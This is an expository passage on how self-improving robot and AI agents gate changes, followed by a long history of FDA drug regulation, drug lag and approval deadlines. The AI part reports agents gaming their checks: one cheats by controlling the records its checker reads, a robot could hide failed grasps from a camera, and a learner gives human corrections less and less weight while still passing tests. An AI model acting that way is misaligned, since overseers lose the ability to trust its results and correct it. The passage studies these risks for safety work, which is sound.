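Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, separated the parts more strictly. A language model controls a simulated robot arm through simple tools, and only its written rules and facts may change. A second model reads the failures and proposes new text. A first check rejects rules containing numbers, because the numbers might fit only the practice scenes, and discards any fact that doesn't cite a measurement made by the robot. The new text is then tested in 72 validation episodes. The system keeps it only if it passes at least three more episodes than the current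 text and has no more unsafe episodes than the current text. An episode is unsafe if the arm or gripper touches the table.

People chose these conditions before the runs, and the system couldn't change them. The performance condition is lenient. Yang and Xu estimate that a change with no real effect meets it about 28% of the time, so at least one of four such changes would pass 73% of the time. The safety condition looks stricter but can easily miss rare accidents. A robot that touched the table once in every 100 episodes would get through 72 episodes without a contact almost half the time.

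The system improved a great deal on new kinds of task. The starting text passed 42 of 99 episodes, and the texts from five improvement runs passed 60 to 84. Most of the gain came from doing the same work in fewer requests to the language model, which mattered because each task allowed only 14. A simpler system that kept every new set of lessons fell to 24 of 99 after four rounds. It also lacked other parts of the procedure, so the difference can't be attributed to the gate alone. Its score on practice tasks was still rising when its score on new tasks had halved.

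Yang and Xu then let the system rewrite the instructions that guide its proposals. They required the new version to score higher on two sets of new tasks with no increase in unsafe episodes. With three fresh runs per version, the rewritten instructions led to 63 more passes out of 297 on one set and 76 more on the other. But they failed the check because they also led to two unsafe episodes, while the original instructions led to none. Two contacts with the table are too few to show that the new version is more dangerous, especially since it completed more grasps and so had more chances to touch the table. If the researchers had chosen the safety condition after seeing the gains, they could easily have justified ignoring those contacts.

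All seven unsafe episodes in the tests on new tasks had the same cause. Part of the right finger sits 12 mm below the gripper's tip, but the robot's tools report only the tip's position, so the proposing model couldn't learn about the finger. The gate would also have rejected a fact about it, because the gate keeps out invented numbers by requiring a supporting measurement, and none was available. Yang and Xu recommend building a minimum clearance into the software that moves the arm, where the self-improving system can't remove it.

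### How strict the gate should be

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews many self-improving robots, and the results it describes differ on how many changes a gate, the check that decides which changes to keep, should accept. In a synthetic pushing task, a very cautious gate accepted no changes, while a less cautious one accepted 31.6%. In separate runs of the same study, accepting every change led to better learning than either gate. But when another team let an agent revise a robot's instructions and tools, accepting every revision made the robot worse within a few rounds. Keeping a revision only if it beat the current version raised success on new simulated tasks from 51% to 67%.

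These results are compatible if most proposals in the first experiment were useful and many in the second were harmful. A lenient gate does little harm when bad changes are rare or easy to undo. It suited the Darwin Gödel Machine because every agent ran in isolation and the archive preserved all the earlier working versions. Restoring a physical robot's old software won't repair an object it has crushed, so Luo and colleagues want limits on each trial before the gate accepts any change.

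### Separating the proposer from the judge

Luo and colleagues propose that no component that can itself be changed should both propose a change and judge it. Their main evidence is the faulty checker in the SEAR experiment. An agent that can rewrite its own test can appear to make progress by weakening the test, and it may do so by accident. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, describe how the error can then grow. If a system revises its judge using outputs that the same judge selected, the judge's blind spots shape the examples it learns from, and each round can reinforce them.

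The rule is a sensible minimum, but it also has to protect the evidence the judge uses. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's cheating case, the agent proposed the change and a separate checker judged it, so the system formally followed the rule. The agent could still cheat because it controlled the records that the checker used. A robot could do the same by moving a camera so that a failed grasp is out of view. Separate components can also share a weakness. Two copies of one language model may overlook the same problem even if neither can edit the other.

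Separating the judge from the system doesn't make the judge right, either. Yang and Xu's gate was outside the system's control and still couldn't account for the finger. Gong and colleagues point out that a fixed but biased judge can keep selecting bad changes. A fixed judge can also become outdated. Luo and colleagues give the example of a sensor that checks whether a robot has lifted an object. This works while the robot mostly misses, but a better robot may lift the object every time and crush it. Someone then has to add a measure of force, which a ban on changing the judge would hinder.

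A less rigid version of the rule lets the judge change if something else stays fixed. In Luo and colleagues' Red Queen Gödel Machine, learned judges evolve alongside the agents they score, and a new judge replaces the old one only if it does better against a fixed set of known answers. The resulting coding agent solved 82.1% of 28 new tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent trained with an unchanging judge. The difference is only two tasks, from one run of each, so the result shows that a changing judge can work but is weak evidence that it works better. Schmidhuber's theoretical machine can change even the part of itself that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the change is good. Without such proofs, a system has to rely on the fixed answers to check its changes, and people have to choose those answers.

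The rule also doesn't determine how strict the gate should be. People still have to set that, as a total risk budget in Scrivens's theory and as numbers of passes and unsafe episodes in Yang and Xu's system.

Even a well-protected judge may test the wrong thing if it looks only at present behavior. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a change can leave a system's behavior intact while making it harder to correct later. They describe a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections. If it gradually gives corrections less weight, it can keep performing well in every test while the same amount of human feedback changes it less and less. A gate that compares test scores would accept each of these steps. They propose, among other things, a second gate for such changes and tests of how strongly a system still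 responds to a batch of corrections. The evidence so far is mainly theoretical, with one small synthetic study, but the problem matters for any gate that people expect to repair after it makes a mistake.

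## Drug approval after 1962 and the dispute over drug lag

Officials at the FDA, the US drug regulator, have reviewed new medicines before sale since 1938. Congress made the review much stricter in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects abroad. Within about ten years, critics argued that the stricter review did more harm than good because it kept useful medicines from patients. They called the delay drug lag.

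### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Companies sold thalidomide in dozens of countries before anyone knew what it did to a developing baby. FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* describes infants whose hands and feet projected directly from their shoulders and hips.

Under the 1938 law, a company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency didn't object within 60 days, the company could start selling it. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide, recalled that at least one drug reached the market this way, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

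Kelsey joined the FDA in 1960, and thalidomide was one of her first assignments. She rejected the manufacturer's clinical evidence, which was a small number of reports, mostly testimonials from doctors. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) recounts that she also rejected a second set of studies. In early 1961 she read that some long-term users had developed a painful and possibly permanent tingling in their hands and feet, and she thought this was too serious a side effect for a simple sleeping pill. Researchers in Germany and Australia had not yet linked the drug to birth defects. Kelsey kept it off the market because the evidence for its safety was poor.

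Thalidomide also harmed some babies in the United States, where the law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for testing with almost no supervision. According to Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, about 20,000 Americans received thalidomide this way, and ten women who took it early in pregnancy had babies with deformities. Doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Seidman credits luck, and a degree of courage that no system should count on, with preventing wider harm.

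The Kefauver-Harris amendments of October 1962 required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, using adequate and well-controlled studies. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, calls this "a revolutionary requirement". Companies also had to submit their plans for human trials to the FDA, which could stop a trial or order changes. They could advertise only the effects that the agency had accepted.

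The requirement that drugs be proven effective came from Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings, which began in 1959 and dealt largely with expensive drugs of doubtful value. It would not have stopped thalidomide, which did work as a sedative, but public alarm over the drug got the bill through Congress.

The amendments also ended the automatic approval of drugs that reviewers had not acted on within 60 days. Before 1962, an overworked reviewer's inaction risked a false approval, but afterwards it kept the drug off the market and so risked a false rejection. Applications grew much longer too. Parke-Davis, a drug company, submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 pages for an anesthetic ten years later.

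### What Britain had and the United States lacked

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the United States with Britain, which did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), he counted the new drugs that each country introduced from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many became available only in Britain as only in the United States.

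The gap still appears in *The drug lag*, a later count covering 1977 to 1987, which reports that Britain was first with 114 drugs and the United States with 41. Britain's average lead was 2.9 years for cancer drugs and 5.1 years for respiratory drugs.

A country with more drugs isn't necessarily better off, so Wardell also reviewed the medical evidence on most of the missing drugs and surveyed doctors. British doctors considered the drugs important. American doctors were mostly unaware of them, but those who knew of them generally wanted them. British patients suffered more side effects from new drugs, but Wardell judged this harm small compared with the benefits and concluded that American caution had done more harm than good.

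Econlib cites Wardell's estimate that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from less safe sedatives because nitrazepam, a sleeping pill, reached the United States five years later than Britain. The estimate depends on how many people would have switched to nitrazepam and survived, which nobody could observe, and thalidomide had also once looked like a safer sleeping pill.

Wardell and a colleague pointed out that some patients with asthma or heart failure could take the heart drug practolol when they couldn't tolerate propranolol, the similar drug sold in the United States. But in 1975 its manufacturer withdrew practolol from general use in Britain because it had damaged patients' eyes, blinding some. Practolol had looked like a false rejection in the United States, but approving it would probably have been a mistake.

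Critics of the FDA often compare drug safety between countries. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) lists such comparisons among its evidence that the agency does net harm. A common measure, the number of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons, can easily mislead because it depends partly on how many drugs a country approves. If one country approves 200 drugs and withdraws 8, while another approves 100 and withdraws 4, the first has twice as many withdrawals but the same withdrawal rate. The number also depends on how well a country monitors drugs after they go on sale, which Britain emphasized more than the United States did. A higher British count could therefore reflect more drugs, worse drugs or better monitoring.

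### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate the economic cost of the 1962 amendments. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with a single active ingredient that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, he fitted an equation to the years from 1948 to 1962:

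*n* = *a* + 471*X* + 46*P* − 0.67*N*

Here *n* is the number of new drugs in a year, *a* is a constant, *X* and *P* are the logarithms of recent prescriptions and of recent spending on doctors, and *N* is the number of drugs already introduced. In this model, companies want more drugs on sale when the market grows, and each year they close about two-thirds of the gap between the number they want and the number they have. The equation accounted for 80% of the variation before 1962. For later years, it predicted about 41 new drugs annually, roughly 25 more than appeared. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

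He then estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth, using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay. Someone who would pay $5 for a prescription that sells for $3 gains a surplus of $2. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the total surplus is

½ × (price at which nobody would buy − actual price) × quantity sold

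The table gives his figures for the first year after a drug's introduction. Prices are multiples of the price of older drugs of the same type.

| | Drugs introduced 1960–62 | Drugs introduced 1964–69 |
|---|---|---|
| Price at which nobody would buy | 1.87 | 1.39 |
| Actual price | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| New drugs' share of prescriptions | 12.6% | 5.5% |
| Consumer surplus per year | $51.9 million | $9.9 million |

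The difference is $42 million a year for each year's new drugs. Patients keep using a drug for years, so Peltzman treated the loss as permanent and discounted it at 10% a year, which gives a present value of $420 million.

This would overstate the loss if advertising had fooled doctors into buying useless drugs before 1962. But then, he reasoned, demand for those drugs should have fallen as doctors learned the truth. Drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 had the same average market share after four years as after one, 8.3%, and their relative price fell only slightly. After correcting for this decline, he put the loss at about $330 million to $400 million for each year's drugs. Weaker price competition added about $50 million. Savings on ineffective drugs were at most about $150 million, even on a pessimistic reading of expert drug ratings. The net cost equaled a tax of 5% to 10% on the $5 billion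 that Americans spent on prescriptions.

Peltzman described these figures as orders of magnitude. They also leave out unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs, which he analyzed separately. Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative, because nobody knew how many disasters the amendments had prevented or how many major advances they had delayed. Peltzman nevertheless suggested that Americans would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide to get major advances sooner.

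### Were the missing drugs any good?

At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson objected that sales don't measure medical value. This is a serious weakness in Peltzman's method, since doctors choose prescription drugs but don't take them or pay for them. If doctors kept prescribing a useless drug out of habit, its steady sales would count as a benefit.

Peltzman had anticipated the objection and compared his results with expert opinion. Hospitals, whose committees often choose which drugs to stock, were slow to buy the drugs introduced just before the amendments. After one year, these drugs made up 5.6% of hospital sales in their categories, compared with 14.0% outside hospitals. After four years, the hospital share had risen to 11.8%, while the share outside hospitals had hardly changed. If the committees had been right to hold back, the share outside hospitals should have fallen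 as other doctors gradually abandoned the drugs.

The American Medical Association's (AMA) drug ratings are less favorable to Peltzman's argument. He used them to identify drugs that might be ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative. He found 16 such drugs among the 80 rated drugs from 1960 to 1962, and 9 among the 94 from 1964 to 1970. The number of these doubtful drugs fell from about 5 to about 1 per year, while the number of effective drugs fell from about 21 to about 12.

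Peltzman concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect as the amendments. But a quota would have cut doubtful and effective drugs in the same proportion, whereas doubtful drugs fell by about three-quarters and effective ones by a little over 40%. The amendments seem to have been somewhat selective, although with only 25 doubtful drugs in total, the difference could be due to chance. Patients still lost many drugs that the AMA considered effective.

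The FDA maintained that the number of truly important drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years, but that finding depends on who decides which drugs are important. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, found that most academic lists showed a decline, as did at least one earlier FDA ranking.

### Other causes of the decline

The number of new drugs was already falling before the amendments, from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before they passed. Peltzman's equation accounted for nearly all of this earlier fall. But it included only the demand for drugs, so anything else that changed after 1962 would also have counted as an effect of the law.

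Several other things also changed. FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt argued that researchers had already made the easier discoveries, and noted that the number of new drugs was also falling in England, France and Germany. Better science had made safety tests more thorough and more expensive, and companies might have adopted them even without the 1962 law. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott told the Senate that companies would have tested fewer risky drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

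Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the effect of regulation from these other causes. Scientific difficulties and the memory of thalidomide should have affected both countries, but only the United States adopted the 1962 amendments. For each country, they took the number of new drugs that its industry discovered and introduced at home and divided it by the industry's research spending about five years earlier.

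| Period | US drugs per $1 million of research | British drugs per $1 million of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between the first period and 1966–70, productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and nearly threefold in Britain. If American productivity would have fallen only as much as Britain's without the amendments, the amendments roughly doubled the cost of each new American drug. Using statistical models, the researchers estimated that the amendments multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total rise.

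This comparison is better evidence than Peltzman's because it attributes only part of the decline to the law. It probably understates the effect of regulation, since Britain also introduced safety reviews in 1963 and British companies had to meet American rules to sell in the United States. But the British figures begin in 1960, so only two years represent the period before the amendments. The comparison also measures the cost of developing drugs, not the health that patients gained or lost. An economist on the staff of a federal review panel concluded that the available evidence could not support a firm judgment about the amendments' overall effect on consumers.

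### Who gets the blame

Critics of the agency also offer a reason why a regulator would be too cautious, for example in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, doctors can often name the patients it injured. Newspapers can print their pictures, and Congress can ask which official signed the approval. If the agency delays a good drug, patients die of the disease they already had. Their families may never learn that a treatment existed, or that one would have existed if the cost of approval had not stopped a company from developing it. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore demand more evidence than the patients' interests justify.

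Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives and cause 50 deaths. An official who counted all deaths equally would approve it. An official who gave each death from delay less than 5% of the weight of a death from the drug would reject it, since 5% of 1,000 is 50. The official needn't be selfish or even aware of the bias. A harm that nobody measures has almost no influence on the decision, as with flattery in ChatGPT's training.

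Congress behaved as this argument predicts. Schmidt said that there had been too many hearings criticizing drug approvals to count over the previous ten years, but that the FDA could not find one in its history about a failure to approve a drug.

Other pressures pushed the FDA towards approval. Companies were in constant contact with reviewers, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader claimed that industry pressure was a thousand times greater than that from consumer groups. In 1974, eleven FDA scientists said that their superiors harassed them when they questioned a drug and always supported them when they recommended approval. A federal investigation later confirmed that managers had sidelined reviewers who were adversarial towards companies, and had sometimes broken the law in doing so. It found that the managers had acted mainly because they believed the agency was too hostile to new drugs,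 not because industry controlled them.

In *Reputation and Power*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter gives a broader account of the FDA's motives, arguing that the agency's reputation was the main source of its power and also limited what it could do. He says in the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010) that the public values the agency because people believe it has kept them safe. A false approval threatens that belief. But the FDA also needs the respect of scientists, doctors and companies, who may notice when it keeps out a useful drug. A concern for reputation can therefore produce delay or speed, depending on whose opinion matters most at the time. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. *Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, praises Carpenter's history but finds the book less useful on what motivates regulators.

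The AIDS epidemic tested the theory that blame drives caution, because it made the victims of delay visible. People with AIDS knew they were likely to die soon and knew which experimental drugs they wanted. In October 1988, more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access. Later that month, the agency issued rules to speed up the development and review of drugs for life-threatening diseases. The protest wasn't the only cause, since the White House had already asked for such rules, and the FDA had approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, in under four months the year before. Still, the episode fits the theory, because the agency moved faster once patients could blame it for delay. It also shows that the bias isn't permanent, although patients can't organize in the same way for a drug that nobody has developed or that they have never heard of.

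### Vioxx

The incentive argument assumes that people can see who has been harmed by a false approval. They could with thalidomide, which caused a rare and unmistakable deformity, but not with Vioxx (rofecoxib), a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 until September 2004. Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common among older people anyway, so a doctor treating one patient couldn't tell whether the drug was to blame. Merck withdrew it after a trial on colorectal cancer revealed the danger.

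David Graham, an FDA safety official, and colleagues examined the records of 1.4 million Californians who had taken anti-inflammatory drugs. They found a 34% higher risk of coronary heart disease with Vioxx than with other such painkillers, according to The Tan Sheet's *Graham Vioxx study*. To estimate the national harm, they combined risks from Merck's clinical trials with the number of people who had taken the drug, according to BioEd Online. They arrived at 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Dawn's *More evidence of Vioxx heart risks* quotes Graham as saying that about 44% of such cases nationally were fatal. If that rate also applied to Vioxx users, about 39,000 to 62,000 of the extra cases were fatal.

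This estimate depends heavily on the assumed risk. If a million people would normally suffer 10,000 heart attacks in a year, a 34% increase adds 3,400 and a 60% increase adds 6,000. Patients in trials may also differ from those who take the drug later. The choice of comparison matters too, because other painkillers can affect the heart. In the same study, people who took naproxen, an older painkiller, had a 14% higher risk than users of other anti-inflammatory drugs.

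Even the lower figure would make Vioxx far deadlier than the nitrazepam delay by Wardell's estimate. But people noticed these two drugs because something seemed to have gone wrong, so comparing them can't show which kind of error the FDA makes more often. Both death tolls are an estimated risk multiplied by an estimated number of people, and nobody can identify the individual victims in either. Seidman warned in 1977 that the preference for identifiable victims could also lead to too little protection when a danger is spread thinly over many people, as it was with Vioxx.

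### A balance that nobody wrote down

Congress required proof of safety and effectiveness but didn't say how much delay that proof was worth, so FDA officials had to decide. In the 1973 hearings, they testified that the benefits of regulation far outweighed its risks, but they had not measured either. They also rejected Peltzman's approach because they saw no way to price a human life or a severe birth defect. This is a reasonable objection to measuring such harm in money, but every time the agency decided on a drug, it still had to weigh that harm against the needs of patients waiting for treatment.

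The balance depended heavily on who was in charge. FDA staff told Seidman that one official with the power to block heart drugs distrusted companies and thought there were already enough drugs on the market. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Managers then decided there was a lag, reorganized the department and approved several of these drugs. In 1973, the FDA told the Senate that Americans were not missing any significant drug of proven safety and effectiveness. In 1974, under new leadership, the head of its Bureau of Drugs withdrew that statement and called some lag an inevitable result of the law's standards.

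The FDA could therefore correct its own excessive caution, and Wardell told Congress in 1974 that it had improved markedly. But the agency did not state how many deaths from delay it would accept to prevent one death from a bad drug, so outsiders could not check whether the new balance was better. Congress later pushed for faster reviews through user fees and deadlines, and economists have calculated approval thresholds from explicit weights on the two errors, approving a bad drug and delaying a good one.

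## Faster drug approval since 1992

In 1992, Congress and the FDA made two changes that brought new drugs to patients sooner, reducing the delays that critics had called drug lag. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) let the agency charge drug companies for reviewing their applications, in return for deciding most of them by a deadline. Accelerated approval let companies sell some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, provided they confirmed the benefit later. Researchers have since tried to measure how many bad drugs the changes let through.

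### Fees in return for deadlines

Before PDUFA, the FDA had faced no time limits on new drug reviews for two decades. PDUFA set deadlines that run from the date a company submits its application. By 1997, the agency had to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within 6 (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007, *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review*). Priority drugs are those that improve significantly on existing treatments or treat a disease that has none. When Congress renewed the program in 1997, it cut the standard deadline to 10 months, phased in over five years.

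Congress had to renew the fee program every five years or it would expire, and it tied renewal to the FDA's record on deadlines, though no law punished the agency for a late decision. By 2008, fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on new drug reviews. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing the staff it had hired with the fees.

Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The deadlines may not explain the whole drop, because the fees also paid for more reviewers. The FDA's drug center had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005.

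The targets count decisions rather than approvals, so the FDA can meet a deadline by turning a drug down, which often just sends the work back to the company. They also count only whether a decision is on time. Under the original 12-month deadline for standard drugs, a decision after 13 months counted as late, and so did one after 30. Reviewers therefore had a strong reason to finish by month 12 but much less reason to hurry once they had missed it.

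### Approvals just before the deadline

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) tested whether reviewers responded in this way. The study covered 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, it estimated the approval hazard, which is the chance that the FDA approves a drug in that month if it hasn't already done so. If 100 drugs are still under review when a month begins and the FDA approves 5 of them during it, the hazard is 5%.

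The table gives some of their estimates for standard drugs, as multiples of a common baseline.

| Month of review | Before the deadlines | 12-month deadline | 10-month deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 14 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The peak appeared at month 12 when the deadline was 12 months and moved to month 10 when Congress shortened it. A general trend towards faster reviews would not produce a peak that moves with the deadline. The fall after the 10-month deadline was less clear, because the difference between month 10 and the next two months could be due to chance.

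Priority drugs showed a similar pattern. The hazard in month 6, the deadline month, was about eight times the hazard in month 4 and twelve times that in month 8. It was still high in month 7, so some decisions came slightly after the deadline. Before 1992, the hazard in month 6 was unusually low.

### Were the rushed drugs less safe?

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who traces the FDA's power to its reputation, and his coauthors Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn had already published a study of these drugs' safety in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They looked at 313 drugs approved from 1993 to 2004. Of the 97 approved in the two months before a deadline, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the most prominent warning on an American drug label. The figure for the other 216 was 3%.

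The FDA disputed the data, saying that it could not reproduce the numbers and that its own records gave different approval times. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the agency's drug center, said the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, most unsafe drugs would be near-deadline drugs even if the deadline did no harm. But this can't by itself explain a difference in rates, which already allow for the size of each group. More seriously, Throckmorton's description didn't fit the study's count, in which less than a third of the drugs were close to a deadline, so the two sides disagreed about which drugs belonged in which group.

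In July 2008, Carpenter published corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He admitted that the team had missed four or five black-box warnings, and said that the FDA had missed many too. In the new data, which covered drugs approved through 2005, severe problems affected 15% of the 88 drugs approved shortly before their deadlines and 5% of the 226 others. The corrections reduced the ratio between the two rates from more than four to about three.

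The 2012 study used 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease each one treated, the year of submission, priority status, the company's experience and how many drugs already existed for the same disease. The odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for near-deadline drugs. If 5% of other drugs received a warning, about 15% of near-deadline drugs would. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high, but this estimate is very uncertain because withdrawals are rare. The study's standard error implies a 95% range from about 1.5 to 32. Near-deadline drugs also had more safety alerts.

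A simpler explanation is that reviewers take longer over difficult drugs. The drugs still undecided in month 11 could be riskier ones that would have caused problems whenever the FDA approved them. If that were the whole explanation, drugs approved after the deadline should have caused at least as many problems. But in the 2007 paper, Carpenter and colleagues found that near-deadline drugs had substantially different records from drugs approved either later or very early. This makes difficulty a less convincing explanation, but doesn't rule it out. A company whose drug misses the deadline may use the time to supply new evidence, and drugs approved late may be safer for that reason.

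The researchers think the end of the review suffers most, which is when reviewers usually settle the label's wording, including the warnings to doctors. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained that they had to rush to finish labels and had too little time to consult outside advisers. The 2012 study found that drugs under the deadline system were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. Near-deadline drugs also seemed less likely to go before one than other drugs, but this result was significant in only one of two models.

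Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug reviews, rejected the idea that deadlines compromised safety. She called them guidelines and said, "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready." Another official had authorized managers to miss a deadline if necessary. Carpenter accepted that nobody could identify a particular drug for which two more months would have made the difference.

CTV News listed Vioxx among the drugs approved near the deadline, along with three others that were later withdrawn: the painkiller Bextra, the diabetes drug Rezulin and the cholesterol drug Baycol. But the results of the trial that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx came five years after approval. Two more months of review might have led to a stronger warning on the label but would not have provided the evidence from that trial.

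### Life-years gained and lost

Comparing near-deadline drugs with other drugs doesn't measure how much patients gained from getting nearly all drugs sooner. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to weigh that gain against the harm from unsafe drugs. They estimated that PDUFA was worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and drug companies together, equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They put the loss from unsafe drugs at no more than 56,000 life-years.

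The researchers estimated the gain from economic data. They used approval times to estimate how much sooner drugs went on sale, and sales to estimate what earlier access was worth to buyers and sellers. For example, if a drug provides $50 million a year in consumer surplus and company profit, society gains roughly an extra $50 million when it arrives a year earlier. They added up these gains across drugs and converted the total into life-years.

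Both ends of the range of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years imply a conversion rate of $100,000 per life-year. The estimate is therefore a sum of money converted into life-years, not a count of people who lived longer. Like Peltzman's estimate of the cost of the 1962 amendments, it depends on the assumption that what people pay for a drug reflects how much good it does.

The loss comes from drugs that companies submitted in the program's first ten years and later withdrew for safety reasons. Philipson and colleagues call 56,000 life-years an extreme upper bound because they attributed every one of these withdrawals to PDUFA and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Both assumptions exaggerate the harm, because some of the drugs would have reached the market even under slower reviews, and many patients benefited from the withdrawn drugs.

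How far the gain exceeds the loss depends heavily on the value placed on a life-year. In a related paper, Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion at most. For 56,000 life-years, that cost implies a value of $100,000 to about $300,000 per life-year. At $300,000, the $14 billion to $31 billion gain would equal only 47,000 to 103,000 life-years, and the upper bound on the loss would fall within that range. The benefit still looks larger than the cost in most combinations of these figures, but by much less than the headline figures suggest.

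The upper bound could also be too low, despite its generous assumptions, because it depends on how many people the withdrawn drugs killed. If each of the 39,000 to 62,000 deaths implied by David Graham's figures for Vioxx shortened a life by only two years, Vioxx alone would account for 78,000 to 124,000 lost life-years. The bound also leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings, such as the diabetes drug Avandia.

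The researchers also lowered their low-end estimate of the gain to 140,000 life-years, from 180,000 in the working paper, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005). *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, NBER's summary of that paper, adds that the calculation combines all classes of drug. Cancer drugs and allergy drugs that arrive sooner are both counted by their sales, so the total can't show where speed was worth the risk.

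### How both findings can be true

Philipson and colleagues compared a world with PDUFA to one without it, while Carpenter's teams compared drugs approved at different times in the review cycle. So faster reviews could have benefited patients overall even though the deadlines made some decisions worse. According to the 2012 study, the deadlines may still have had a net benefit.

An invented example shows how. Suppose the FDA approves 300 drugs under the deadlines, each a year earlier than before, and that the earlier access saves 1,000 life-years per drug, or 300,000 in total. Suppose also that the agency approves 100 of the drugs just before the deadline, and that haste raises the number with severe problems from 5 to 15. If each of the 10 additional problem drugs causes the loss of 5,000 life-years, the total loss is 50,000, and the law is clearly worth having.

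The law could still be better. If giving those 100 drugs two more months of review prevented the 10 additional problems, the delay would lose about 17,000 life-years and save 50,000. An estimate of the law's total effect can't show this, because it combines the speed gained from additional staff and ordinary urgency with the haste in the last two months.

The same penalty for lateness can also correct one reviewer's bias toward delay and lead another reviewer to approve a drug too early. Suppose each month of delay does patients 10 units of harm. For one drug, a thirteenth and a fourteenth month of review would each prevent 15 units of harm, and each further month would prevent 5, so the best time to approve it is after 14 months. A reviewer who counts only 2 units of harm per month of delay, because nobody blames the agency for it, would keep reviewing the drug long after that. A reviewer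 who counts all 10 units but faces a penalty equal to 20 units for missing a 12-month deadline would approve the drug at 12 months, because two more months of review would bring a net gain of only 10 units.

The penalty matters less when the doubts are serious. If each of the two extra months would prevent 50 units of harm, waiting would gain 80 units, and even the second reviewer would miss the deadline. Woodcock may therefore have been right that the FDA held back drugs it considered unready, while the deadline still hurried drugs about which the agency had moderate, unresolved doubts.

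### Accelerated approval

PDUFA shortened the FDA's review of an application, and accelerated approval shortens the trials that come before it. When a disease progresses slowly, a company may need years to show that a drug helps patients live longer. Rules the FDA issued in December 1992, largely in response to AIDS, let it approve a drug for a serious condition based on the drug's effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. For HIV drugs this was originally the number of certain immune cells in the blood, and for cancer drugs it is often whether tumors shrink. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

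A surrogate endpoint is a proxy, like the user ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. A drug can shrink tumors without extending life if the cancer soon grows back or the side effects kill some patients. But a good surrogate saves lives by getting effective drugs to patients sooner. The FDA gave accelerated approval to the leukemia drug imatinib in 2001, less than three years after the first patients received it, and long-term results later confirmed that it worked extremely well.

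Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined how often this happens with cancer drugs in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024). They followed 46 accelerated approvals the FDA granted from 2013 to 2017, each for one use of one drug. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them, or 43%. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still unresolved.

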